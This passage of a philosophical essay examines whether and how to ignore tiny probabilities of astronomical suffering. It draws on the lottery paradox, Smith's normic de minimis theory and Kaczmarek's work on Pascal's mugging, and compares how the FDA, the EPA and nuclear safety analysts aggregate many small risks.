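2. He improves Z's certain life until it is very good, just short of great. This doesn't help Z, since only great lives matter to the comparison.
3. In the ignored possibility, he replaces Z's result with heaven and A's with hell.
4. In the most probable case, where A used to lead to no life at all, he makes it lead to hell. This doesn't count against A either, because A still offers the better chance of a great life.
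5. He adds about a million more ignored possibilities like the one in step 3, with slightly different values so that the discounter can't merge them.

| | About 0.1% | One in a million | About 99.9%, in a million ignored parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | hell | barely great life | hell |
| Z | very good life | very good life | heaven |

On this view, A is still better. Barrington then puts arbitrarily many people into these outcomes and reaches what he calls the Preposterous Conclusion, that near-certain hell for all of them is better than near-certain heaven.

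His last step depends on how states are divided, and he grants that a discounter could block it by adding up each option's total chance of a great life, which is 99.9% for Z. But adding up doesn't block the fourth step. With only one ignored possibility, Z's total chance of a great life is just under one in a million, so the discounter still prefers near-certain hell to a certain very good life. This is because Superiority gives no weight to suffering when great lives are at stake. Barrington considers giving equal priority to avoiding horrible lives, but replies that A could then lead to a life just short of horrible.

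Someone worried about astronomical suffering has good reason to reject Superiority anyway, and can do so without accepting Ex Ante Pareto. The gunfire case doesn't rely on Superiority, and Kosonen notes that discounters who simply add up welfare must also reject Nebel's inductive step. In Barrington's final choice, such a discounter would still ignore the million improbable parts. On his scale, where hell is −100, heaven is 100 and great lives begin at 80, she would value A at about −100 and Z at about 80, and so choose Z.

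## Believing that no scenario will happen: the lottery paradox

A discounter who ignores a route to astronomical suffering acts as if she believes it won't happen. Philosophers who study belief have long faced a similar problem, because claims that are each nearly certain can be doubtful when combined. Some of their answers suggest that an agent should use something other than probability to decide what to ignore.

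Henry Kyburg described the lottery paradox in 1961. Imagine a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win. Three principles seem reasonable:

1. It is rational to believe anything that is probable enough, for example anything with a probability above 99.5%.
2. If it is rational to believe one thing and rational to believe another, it is rational to believe both together.
3. It is never rational to believe a contradiction.

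Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so under the first principle it is rational to believe that any given ticket will lose. Repeated use of the second principle makes it rational to believe that they will all lose. But the rules guarantee that one ticket will win, so it is also rational to believe that one will, and under the third principle it cannot be rational to believe both.

David Makinson's 1965 preface paradox doesn't involve probabilities. An author has checked every claim in her book and rationally believes each one. She also knows that books like hers always contain mistakes, so she rationally believes, and writes in her preface, that at least one of her claims is false. By the second principle, she should believe that all her claims are true and that at least one is false.

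The twenty variants in the s-risk example resemble the author's claims more than the tickets, because nothing guarantees that any of them will happen. If confidence above 99.5% is enough for belief, which matches the discounting threshold t of 0.5%, an agent may believe the following:

| What won't happen | Her confidence | Enough for belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Any one variant | 99.95% | yes |
| Any one family | 99.75% | yes |
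| Any of nine chosen variants | 99.55% | yes |
| Any of ten chosen variants, or of two families | 99.5% | no |
| Any of the twenty variants | 99% | no |

Her beliefs don't contradict one another, since she doesn't believe that one of the routes will happen. They would if there were 1,991 such variants, because she would then believe of each that it won't happen and, with 99.55% confidence, that one of them will.

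The twenty variants are still a problem if she discounts each scenario separately. When she drops them all and rescales the remaining 99% to 100%, she assumes that none of them will happen, and by her own standard she isn't entitled to believe that.

### Three responses

Kyburg gave up the second principle, and later mocked other philosophers' attachment to it as "conjunctivitis". A conjunction is usually less probable than either of its parts, so combining enough reasonable beliefs can produce an unreasonable one. But the principle is a lot to give up, because people constantly reason by combining their beliefs, and on Kyburg's view an argument with twenty well-supported premises may not support its conclusion. His view also doesn't help someone who discounts each scenario separately, since her calculation combines all twenty beliefs. She could suppose that nine of the variants won't happen,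 but she would have no reason to choose one set of nine over another.

Others reject the first principle and deny that anyone should believe a ticket will lose. Dana Nelkin argued in 2000 that such a belief isn't rational, because it rests only on the odds and nothing connects it to the fact that would make it true. An agent who thinks of the variants as tickets would then not believe that any particular variant won't happen, and would have to count them all. But most ordinary beliefs carry some risk of error too. A driver believes her car is where she parked it, though thieves take a few cars every day. If a small chance of error always ruled out belief, she shouldn't believe that either, so anyone who gives this response needs to explain how her belief differs from the belief that a ticket will lose.

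Hannes Leitgeb keeps the second and third principles and changes the first. In his stability theory of belief, a belief's probability must be high and must stay high whatever the person might learn that is compatible with the belief. In the simplest version, "high" means above one half, so a group of possibilities is stable if each member is more probable than everything outside the group put together. A person may believe whatever follows from a stable group.

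In the lottery, a group that leaves out one ticket fails the test, because each ticket in the group is as likely to win as the one left out. So she can't believe of any ticket that it will lose. But if she asks only whether ticket 7 will win, there are just two possibilities, and "it will lose" passes easily. The beliefs she may hold therefore depend on how she partitions the possibilities.

The s-risk example passes the test when the partition consists of the twenty variants and one good future. The good future's 99% exceeds the 1% outside it, so she may believe that no route will happen. Describing the routes more finely never changes this, because their total stays at 1%, but dividing the good future can. With 98 equally likely kinds of good future, each has a probability of about 1.01%, and she may still believe that no route will happen. With 99 kinds, each has exactly 1%, so no group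 short of the whole partition passes, and she may no longer believe even that a particular variant won't happen.

She could require a probability above 99.5% instead of one half. Then she may believe that variant 7 won't happen if that is her only question, but not if she is considering all twenty variants, because learning that either variant 7 or variant 8 would happen would lower her confidence that it wouldn't be variant 7 to 50%. This stops her from ruling out the variants one by one and then combining the results, but only if she asks about them all together. Leitgeb accepts that belief depends on how the possibilities are partitioned, and treats the partition as part of the context in which someone reasons. That may be tolerable for belief, but a discounter wants a reason to prefer one partition, and the theory doesn't provide one.

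### Ignoring what one knows won't happen

Knowledge seems to require more than a high probability, so perhaps an agent should ignore a possibility only if she knows it won't happen. Kosonen describes a rule, Knowledge-Based Discounting, on which an agent conditionalizes on what she knows and then maximizes expected utility. This protects her from fanaticism only if she knows that the improbable outcomes won't occur. In Pascal's mugging, for example, Pascal could keep his ten livres if he knew that the stranger was lying.

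Under this rule, she can't discount a route just by splitting it up. If she doesn't know that near misses won't happen, dividing them into five versions won't give her that knowledge. It is harder to say whether someone who knows of each route that it won't happen thereby knows that none will.

Suppose she does. Then if she knows of each of Kosonen's asteroids that it will miss, she knows that they will all miss. In the version with 1,000 asteroids, her evidence makes it 98.2% probable that at least one will hit. Nobody can know something false, so she could know that they will all miss only in the rare case where they do. But she can't tell beforehand whether she is in that case, so she can't tell what the rule allows her to ignore.

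Suppose instead that she can know each of the twenty statements without knowing that they are all true. Under the rule, she still conditionalizes on everything she knows, and conditionalizing on each of the twenty is the same as conditionalizing on all of them together. She would then be acting on a claim that she doesn't know.

A defender's best option is to say that, for each variant, she doesn't know that it won't happen, just as most people would say they don't know that their ticket will lose. All twenty variants then count, however she divides them. But she must explain why Pascal can know that the stranger is lying when she can't know that variant 7 won't happen. The stranger's claim may be far less probable than variant 7, but winning a large enough lottery is less probable still, and a ticket's owner doesn't know that it will lose.

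### Ignoring what would be abnormal

Martin Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, offers an explanation that doesn't rely on probability. (He is not the Smith who holds that an agent may ignore outcomes of very low probability.) Most people would drive to a pharmacy to fetch painkillers for a friend's headache, despite the small chance of killing someone on the way. They would not get the painkillers by entering an innocent person in a lottery where a marked ticket means death, even if it had so many tickets that the risk was smaller than that of driving. A death on the road would need a special explanation, such as failed brakes, but the marked ticket coming up would not, because some ticket had to.

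Smith calls an outcome abnormal to the extent that it would need such an explanation. He gives fully normal outcomes a degree of 0 and others higher whole numbers. His rule for combining them is

ab(A or B) = min{ab(A), ab(B)}

since explaining why A or B happened takes only as much as the easier of the two. An agent may ignore any outcome whose abnormality is above a threshold, and she weighs the rest by their probabilities in the usual way. She may never ignore a lottery ticket. All the tickets are equally normal and one of them must win, so each has a degree of 0 however many there are.

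This rule handles division better than a probability threshold does. A group is as normal as its most normal member, so a danger that counts as a whole always has at least one part that counts. Division can still change how much of the danger counts. Suppose each of the twenty variants would cause a loss of one million units, but only one is normal enough to count. If the agent describes all the routes as one risk, her expected loss is 10,000. If she describes four families, only that variant's family counts, and her expected loss after rescaling is about 2,519. If she describes the twenty variants separately, it is about 505. But Smith proves that further division changes nothing once all the possibilities within each outcome are equally abnormal. An agent therefore has a reason to describe outcomes that finely, and in this case she gives up 100 units for the precaution under all three descriptions.

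Smith ends with a problem for his own theory that closely fits s-risks. In his example, twenty supports hold up a damaged roof, which will collapse if any one of them fails. Engineers have tested each support, so each failure would be improbable and abnormal. The probabilities add up, but by the formula above the collapse is no more abnormal than the failure of a single support, so an agent deciding whether to move in may be able to ignore it. The same holds for any number of supports. With 1,000 of them, each with an independent 0.4% chance of failing, the roof would almost certainly fall, and she could still move in. Likewise, if all the routes to astronomical suffering were abnormal enough, she could ignore them whether their total probability was 1% or 50%.

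Smith leaves the problem open. He points out that she could choose a stricter threshold, but that this looks ad hoc without an independent reason. He adds that a probability threshold does no better, since she could divide the collapse into many improbable versions. That is true of a threshold applied to each outcome, but Tail Discounting would add those versions together and count the collapse. In *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, Smith (2026) answers a related objection by Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson, that risks add up. He argues that a different understanding of maximal risk partly avoids their criticisms.

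Stefánsson and Lundgren object that nobody should ignore the most extreme risks, however abnormal they are. Smith replies in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* with the example of a shopper choosing between two grocery shops. The road to one shop passes some diplomatic buildings, so driving there slightly raises the chance of hitting an envoy's car, wrecking urgent negotiations and starting a nuclear war. If the shopper counted that possibility, it could outweigh the prices and the length of the drive. Smith thinks she may ignore it, although he also allows her to maximize ordinary expected utility. Similarly, if the routes to an s-risk are abnormal enough, it could be rational either to take a precaution against them or to decline it.

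### Whether better evidence separates a route from a mugging

Writers on s-risks describe mechanisms, such as a sign error in a program, whereas the stranger in Pascal's mugging offers only his word. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek tries to capture this difference with two offers of equal expected value. In one, a shifty man asks for pocket change and promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension with a magic spell. In the other, a warlord is withholding medicine from millions of children and will release it in return for the change if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would pay the warlord but not the man with the spell. Snow in Los Angeles is rare, but it fits how people already think the world works.

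He first considers letting an agent ignore any outcome that would force a big enough change in her understanding of the world, averaged over the theories she takes seriously. He rejects this because of an imagined device that destroys the world if string theory is true and does nothing if a rival theory is true. If she gives each theory a 50% chance, the average change might be big enough for her to ignore the disaster, but switching on the device would still be reckless. He finally proposes that an agent may ignore an outcome if it happens only on theories that she scarcely believes and that together receive a tiny share of her confidence.

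The word "together" keeps a theory with a 10% chance of being true from becoming negligible when she divides it into 200 versions. But the test still applies to one outcome at a time, so the division problem can arise among theories instead of outcomes. Suppose each of the twenty variants could happen only if a different strange theory were true, and she gives each theory a 0.05% chance. If a share below t is tiny, she may ignore every variant, even though the theories on which at least one happens have a combined share of 1%.

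Most of the published routes would probably pass Kaczmarek's test. A programmer's mistake breaks no law of nature, and the estimates of how many minds a star could support assume new technology but no new laws. By contrast, Kaczmarek notes that a mugger who keeps raising his promise must eventually claim something that contradicts the agent's understanding of the world, because that understanding limits what one person can do. But someone who gives almost no credence to computer programs being able to suffer could ignore every route that needs digital victims, no matter how good the evidence about AI systems or their builders is. Kaczmarek also admits that people's best understanding has been badly wrong before.

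Smith's theory makes the quality of the evidence matter in another way, because he judges abnormality relative to what the agent knows. Building materials sometimes release radon, a radioactive gas, though usually in tiny amounts. If that is all a builder knows, a high level in one batch wouldn't need a special explanation, so she isn't permitted to ignore that possibility. If the batch has passed thorough tests, a high level would need explaining, and she may be able to ignore the possibility. On this view, a route that nobody has investigated resembles the untested batch, even if its estimated probability is low. In Rethink Priorities' defense of rounding down, by contrast, coarse evidence is a reason to ignore a risk. Smith's view seems safer for dangers, because ignorance about a batch is no sign that it is harmless.

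An expected value maximizer would object to both views that the probability already reflects the quality of the evidence. Suppose an agent weighs everything she knows and assigns a probability of 0.05% each to a mugger's threat and a near miss, and the same number of people would suffer in either case. If she counts only the near miss, she ignores half of the expected suffering because its cause is harder to believe in, even though her estimate already accounts for that. A mugger could also invent a mechanism, so an agent who gives extra weight to routes with a described mechanism needs to check that someone has tested the steps.

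## How safety regulators treat many small risks

Government agencies oversee thousands of chemicals, waste sites and machines, most of which have only a tiny chance of killing any particular person. Many agencies follow the de minimis principle, which lets them ignore a small enough risk or treat it much more lightly. The name comes from the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, "the law does not concern itself with trifles."

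An agency that applies the principle has to decide what counts as one risk. Regulators and engineers have made that choice differently for food packaging, contaminated land and nuclear power.

### Food packaging: one substance at a time

Traces of chemicals pass into food from packaging and processing equipment. US law treats such a chemical as a food additive, and in the 1990s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) typically took one to two years to fully review one. The FDA's *Food Additives; Threshold of Regulation for Substances Used in Food-Contact Articles* (1995) exempted substances that make up no more than 0.5 parts per billion of a person's diet. The main condition was that nobody had shown that the substance causes cancer and nothing in its chemical structure suggested that it might.

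The FDA derived the limit from 477 chemicals that cause cancer in animals. It plotted their potencies on a logarithmic scale and found a bell-shaped curve. Most of the chemicals would each pose a lifetime cancer risk below one in a million to a person who ate them every day at 0.5 parts per billion. An untested substance is very unlikely to be both a carcinogen and far more potent than these. So the FDA concluded that, even if an exempted substance later proved to cause cancer, the lifetime risk would probably be below one in a million.

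The FDA's rule is stricter than probability discounting. The figure of one in a million assumes that the substance is a carcinogen, so the risk from an untested substance, which may not be one, is lower still. The FDA also can't exempt a known carcinogen, because the law treats a carcinogenic additive as unsafe at any dose. Someone who discounts small probabilities would ignore even known dangers if they were improbable enough.

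The limit of 0.5 parts per billion applies to each substance separately. Suppose a person's diet contained 1,000 exempted substances, each at the limit. If each were a carcinogen with a one-in-a-million risk, her combined risk would be about 1 in 1,000. If only one in ten were carcinogens, it would be about 1 in 10,000. Real diets probably come nowhere near this, and the FDA's figures are upper bounds, but testing each substance separately wouldn't reveal the total.

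The FDA did worry about people's combined exposure from several uses of a single substance. A second exemption covers additives it has already approved for food, when their use in packaging adds no more than 1% of the acceptable daily intake. One commenter suggested that the agency later consider raising this limit. The FDA replied that its main concern was several exempted uses of one substance, each near the limit, which together could significantly increase how much of it people eat.

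The FDA also rejected two proposals to change who divides the risks and how. Manufacturers wanted to decide for themselves whether a use qualified for an exemption, but the agency expected different experts to choose different assumptions and reach inconsistent decisions. Others wanted it to exempt a whole class of chemicals after reviewing one or two members. It refused because toxicity can vary greatly within a class, as it does among the 75 dioxins. In its list *Threshold of Regulation (TOR) Exemptions*, last updated in April 2026, the agency still ties each exemption to a specific use of a specific substance.

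### Contaminated land: everything that reaches one person

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adds up more of the risks. Its Superfund program cleans up contaminated sites, where people may be exposed to many chemicals in the soil, water and air. Under current federal regulations, an acceptable exposure to a carcinogen generally adds between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 to a person's lifetime risk of cancer. Officials start from 1 in a million if no other legal standard applies, or if existing standards don't protect people enough because a site has several contaminants or routes of exposure.

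The decision whether to clean up a Superfund site depends on the total risk. In *Role of the Baseline Risk Assessment in Superfund Remedy Selection Decisions*, Clay (1991) told the EPA's regional offices that action is generally warranted if a person's cumulative cancer risk from the site exceeds 1 in 10,000. Below that, action generally isn't warranted unless the site breaks a standard for a particular chemical, threatens the environment or could cause other illnesses.

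Suppose a site has twenty contaminants, each adding a risk of 1 in 100,000. Each risk is a tenth of the 1 in 10,000 limit, and together they are twice the limit, the same proportions as the twenty variants in the s-risk example. Testing each chemical separately would not lead to a cleanup, but the EPA's test of the total risk generally would.

The EPA does use limits for single chemicals, called *Regional Screening Levels (RSLs)* and updated in March 2026, to help officials see whether a site needs further investigation. But the agency warns against using them as cleanup standards, and it considers the total risk from all the chemicals when deciding whether to act.

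The limit on the total isn't sharp either. Clay writes that 1 in 10,000 is "not a discrete line". Officials may accept a slightly higher risk if conditions at the site justify it, and may act on a lower one if, for example, the risk estimate is uncertain. This makes the change at the limit less abrupt than the one a discounter faces at her threshold, but it leaves borderline cases to an official's judgment.

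But this total covers only one person. Clay advises combining risks when they affect the same individual at the same time, as risks from contaminated soil and drinking water might. If fifty people live near a site and each has a risk of 2 in 10,000, the EPA would generally clean up the site, although the contamination would cause only 0.01 cancers on average. If 300 million people each have a risk of one in a million from a packaging chemical, the chemical would cause 300 cancers on average. *De Minimis Considerations in Health Risk Assessment* recommends considering both individual and population risks when setting limits.

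Writers on regulation noticed decades ago that risks from many sources can add up. According to *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, a definition of de minimis risk should allow for several sources, and the adding up of risks had received too little attention. Mumpower (1986), in *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, found that an agency's announced threshold can differ greatly from its effective one, though he expected de minimis strategies to be harmless or beneficial in most cases.

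### Nuclear plants: lowering the cut-off until the total settles

Engineers who assess nuclear plants ignore small items too, but they then check whether the ignored items matter. They break a serious accident down into sequences of failures and estimate how often each would happen. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 50 years, both backup generators fail in one of every 1,000 such cases, and the crew fails to restore power in time in one of every 100 of those. This sequence would happen about once in five million years.

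A large plant has far too many possible sequences to calculate them all. The analyst therefore proceeds as follows:

1. She chooses a cut-off frequency and drops every sequence below it.
2. She adds up the frequencies of the remaining sequences.
3. She lowers the cut-off, often by a factor of ten, and adds them up again.
4. She compares the two totals. If the total has risen noticeably, she lowers the cut-off again.
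5. She stops when lowering the cut-off hardly changes the total.

Suppose, with invented figures, that she stops when the total rises by less than 5%.

| Cut-off (accidents per year) | Sequences kept | Total (accidents per million years) | Rise in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 40 | 6.00 | – |
| 10⁻⁹ | 400 | 7.80 | 30% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 2,400 | 8.40 | 7.7% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 8,400 | 8.58 | 2.1% |

The second row adds 360 sequences, each expected less than once in 100 million years, yet together they raise the total by 30%. The last row adds 6,000 even rarer sequences, which barely change the total. If the number of sequences had grown tenfold with every tenfold drop in frequency, each tenfold step would have added about as much as the one before, and the analyst would have had no reason to think the remaining sequences were negligible.

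The analyst uses the cut-off here to save computing time, not because she thinks rare accidents are unimportant. She reports the total, and the result no longer depends much on where she first set the cut-off.

In the s-risk example, the method works if the agent lowers the cut-off far enough. With a cut-off of 0.5% she finds a total of zero. At 0.05% all twenty variants count and the total is 1%, and at 0.005% it is still 1%. But if she had started at 5%, she would have found zero both there and at 0.5%, and might have stopped. With 1,000 variants of 0.001% each, she would find zero at all four cut-offs from 5% down to 0.005%. An unchanging total of zero is therefore no evidence that the ignored items are negligible, and she needs a separate estimate of the total to compare it with.

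Even when the estimate of total risk has settled, estimates of how much each part contributes can be wrong. Čepin's *Method for Setting up the Truncation Limit of Probabilistic Safety Assessment* reports that cut-offs can cause large relative errors in importance measures, which show how much particular components contribute to the risk. A component that appears only in dropped sequences would seem to contribute nothing. In his examples, a method with stricter requirements for the cut-off reduced some of these errors by more than a factor of ten. Someone choosing which route to astronomical suffering to block would have the same problem, because she needs to know each route's contribution as well as the total.

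### Which risks are small enough

In a 2002 article, *What is a de minimis risk?*, the philosopher Martin Peterson examined several definitions of the term. Stefánsson and Lundgren build on his case in their own argument against de minimis thresholds, and they describe three definitions that he rejects.

The first uses a specific number, such as one in a million. Peterson asks why anyone should ignore a lifetime risk of 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ but not one of 1.00001 × 10⁻⁶. Bernoulli had asked a similar question about 1/100 and 1/99.

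Another definition counts a risk as negligible if nobody could later establish scientifically whether it had led to harm. Peterson objects with an example from Sven Ove Hansson, in which three substances each raise the chance of death by half a percentage point. The first raises it from almost 0% to 0.5%, so investigators can identify the victims. The second raises it from 1% to 1.5%, so they can tell only that it caused about a third of the deaths. The third raises it from 10% to 10.5%, and its effect is lost in random variation. The added risk is the same each time, so it is hard to see why only the last should be negligible.

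The remaining definition compares a human-made risk with the natural rate of the same risk. But some natural risks, such as radon, are not negligible, and some human-made risks have no natural counterpart, as with a sign error in an AI system's goals.

Peterson concludes that the threshold is vague, with no sharp line between risks that are clearly negligible and risks that clearly aren't. He writes that nobody seems to doubt that a lifetime risk of 10⁻¹² is negligible. Stefánsson and Lundgren reply that this depends on how many people bear it. In a population of 10²⁰, such a risk would kill 100 million people on average. Writers on s-risks discuss even larger populations.

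Joseph Fiksel proposed in 1985 that a risk could also count as negligible when its expected loss, rather than its probability, is small enough. Few s-risks would qualify, because their losses are so large. The result can still depend on how the risks are divided. If the agent ignores expected losses below 1,000 units, she ignores each variant, which has an expected loss of 500, but counts each family, which has an expected loss of 2,500.

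### Lundgren and Stefánsson's dilemma

If the threshold depends on how many people are at risk, someone has to decide which people to count together. Suppose a risk of 1 in 10,000 per person is negligible when it affects no more than 1,000 people. A new chemical would impose this risk on everyone in a country of 100,000 people, divided into 100 towns of 1,000. The risk is negligible if each town is assessed separately but not if the whole country is assessed together, and at least one person will almost certainly die.

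Stefánsson and Lundgren argue that neither local nor population-wide decisions about which risks are negligible are acceptable. Local decisions can treat a practically certain death as negligible, which defeats the purpose of a principle meant for risks that make no difference. A population-wide decision would have to cover everyone the chemical might affect over time and the other chemicals that people may introduce later, which no regulator can fully foresee. If regulators may choose the level freely, they can reach contradictory conclusions about the same chemical.

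The EPA's practice shows that there are usable levels between these two, but the problem remains. Suppose there were 10,000 contaminated sites with 100 people near each, all facing a risk just under 1 in 10,000. That risk generally wouldn't warrant action at any one site, though together the sites would cause nearly 100 cancers. The nuclear method does better because a plant has boundaries, so the analyst can keep lowering her cut-off across a model of the whole plant. Nobody has a complete model of all future chemicals.

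One possible defense of thresholds is that they save time and effort. Stefánsson and Lundgren note that the legal scholar Matthew Adler considers this a potential justification but denies that anyone has yet justified a particular threshold. They object that a threshold applied to the whole population would not save effort, because the agency would have to work out the total first. Their objection seems right about the final decision, but less so about the EPA's screening levels, which only decide where officials look more closely.

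Their other objection is that completely ignoring small risks violates statewise dominance. They give the example of two playground paints that are identical except that one slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a very rare condition. An official who ignores that risk must rank the paints equally.

Terje Aven and Seif have defended the de minimis principle as useful for handling risk in practice. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, Stefánsson and Lundgren's 2022 reply, returns to the choice between local and global decisions. Their 2020 article already gave a reason to doubt that better knowledge would help. Even if a regulator applies a threshold only to small risks she has strong evidence about, she still has to decide how many people to count together.

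In *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (2023), Lundgren and Stefánsson raise three objections to Martin Smith's version of the principle, which ignores abnormal outcomes instead of improbable ones. Smith has answered the objections and outlined ways to modify his theory. If a death in any one town would be abnormal enough to ignore, his rule for combining outcomes also permits ignoring a death somewhere in the country. The rule therefore treats the town and the country consistently, but, as in his damaged roof example, it does so by permitting us to ignore an almost certain disaster.

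### What regulators have that is missing for s-risks

Regulators mostly work from lists of known hazards. The EPA can test a site's soil and water, and the FDA reviews named substances in stated uses. A nuclear analyst lists possible failures based on the plant's design, but can still miss a cause that disables several safeguards at once. Nobody has a comparable list of routes to astronomical suffering, and the routes that writers have described overlap.

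Regulators also have measurements. The FDA could estimate the danger of an untested chemical because it knew how potent 477 others were. Records of pumps, valves and generators show how often they fail, so an analyst can multiply those failure rates to estimate the frequency of combined failures far too rare to observe directly. No one has a sample of past s-risks, or of civilizations that avoided them, from which to estimate a rate.

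Safety regulators also decide many similar cases, so they can learn from their mistakes. The FDA has granted many exemptions and can revoke one if new data raise concerns. A mistake about one chemical would harm some people, but the agency could still correct its method, whereas a mistake about astronomical suffering might be permanent, and there may be no second case to learn from.

The harms that regulators add up are also similar. Two chemicals that each cause cancer can share one limit because the outcome is much the same, but the routes to astronomical suffering may lead to outcomes that differ in badness by many orders of magnitude. A limit on the total probability of those routes would give the mildest and worst outcomes the same weight.

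When regulators lack data, they tend to be stricter. Commenters asked the FDA to set a higher limit for substances that long-term tests had shown not to cause cancer. Of 220 chemicals in long-term feeding studies, none had harmful effects below 100 parts per billion, which is 200 times the limit. The FDA refused for the time being because it thought 220 chemicals were too few to represent the rest. An agency that treated s-risks this way would use a lower threshold for a route that nobody had studied than for one it understood well.
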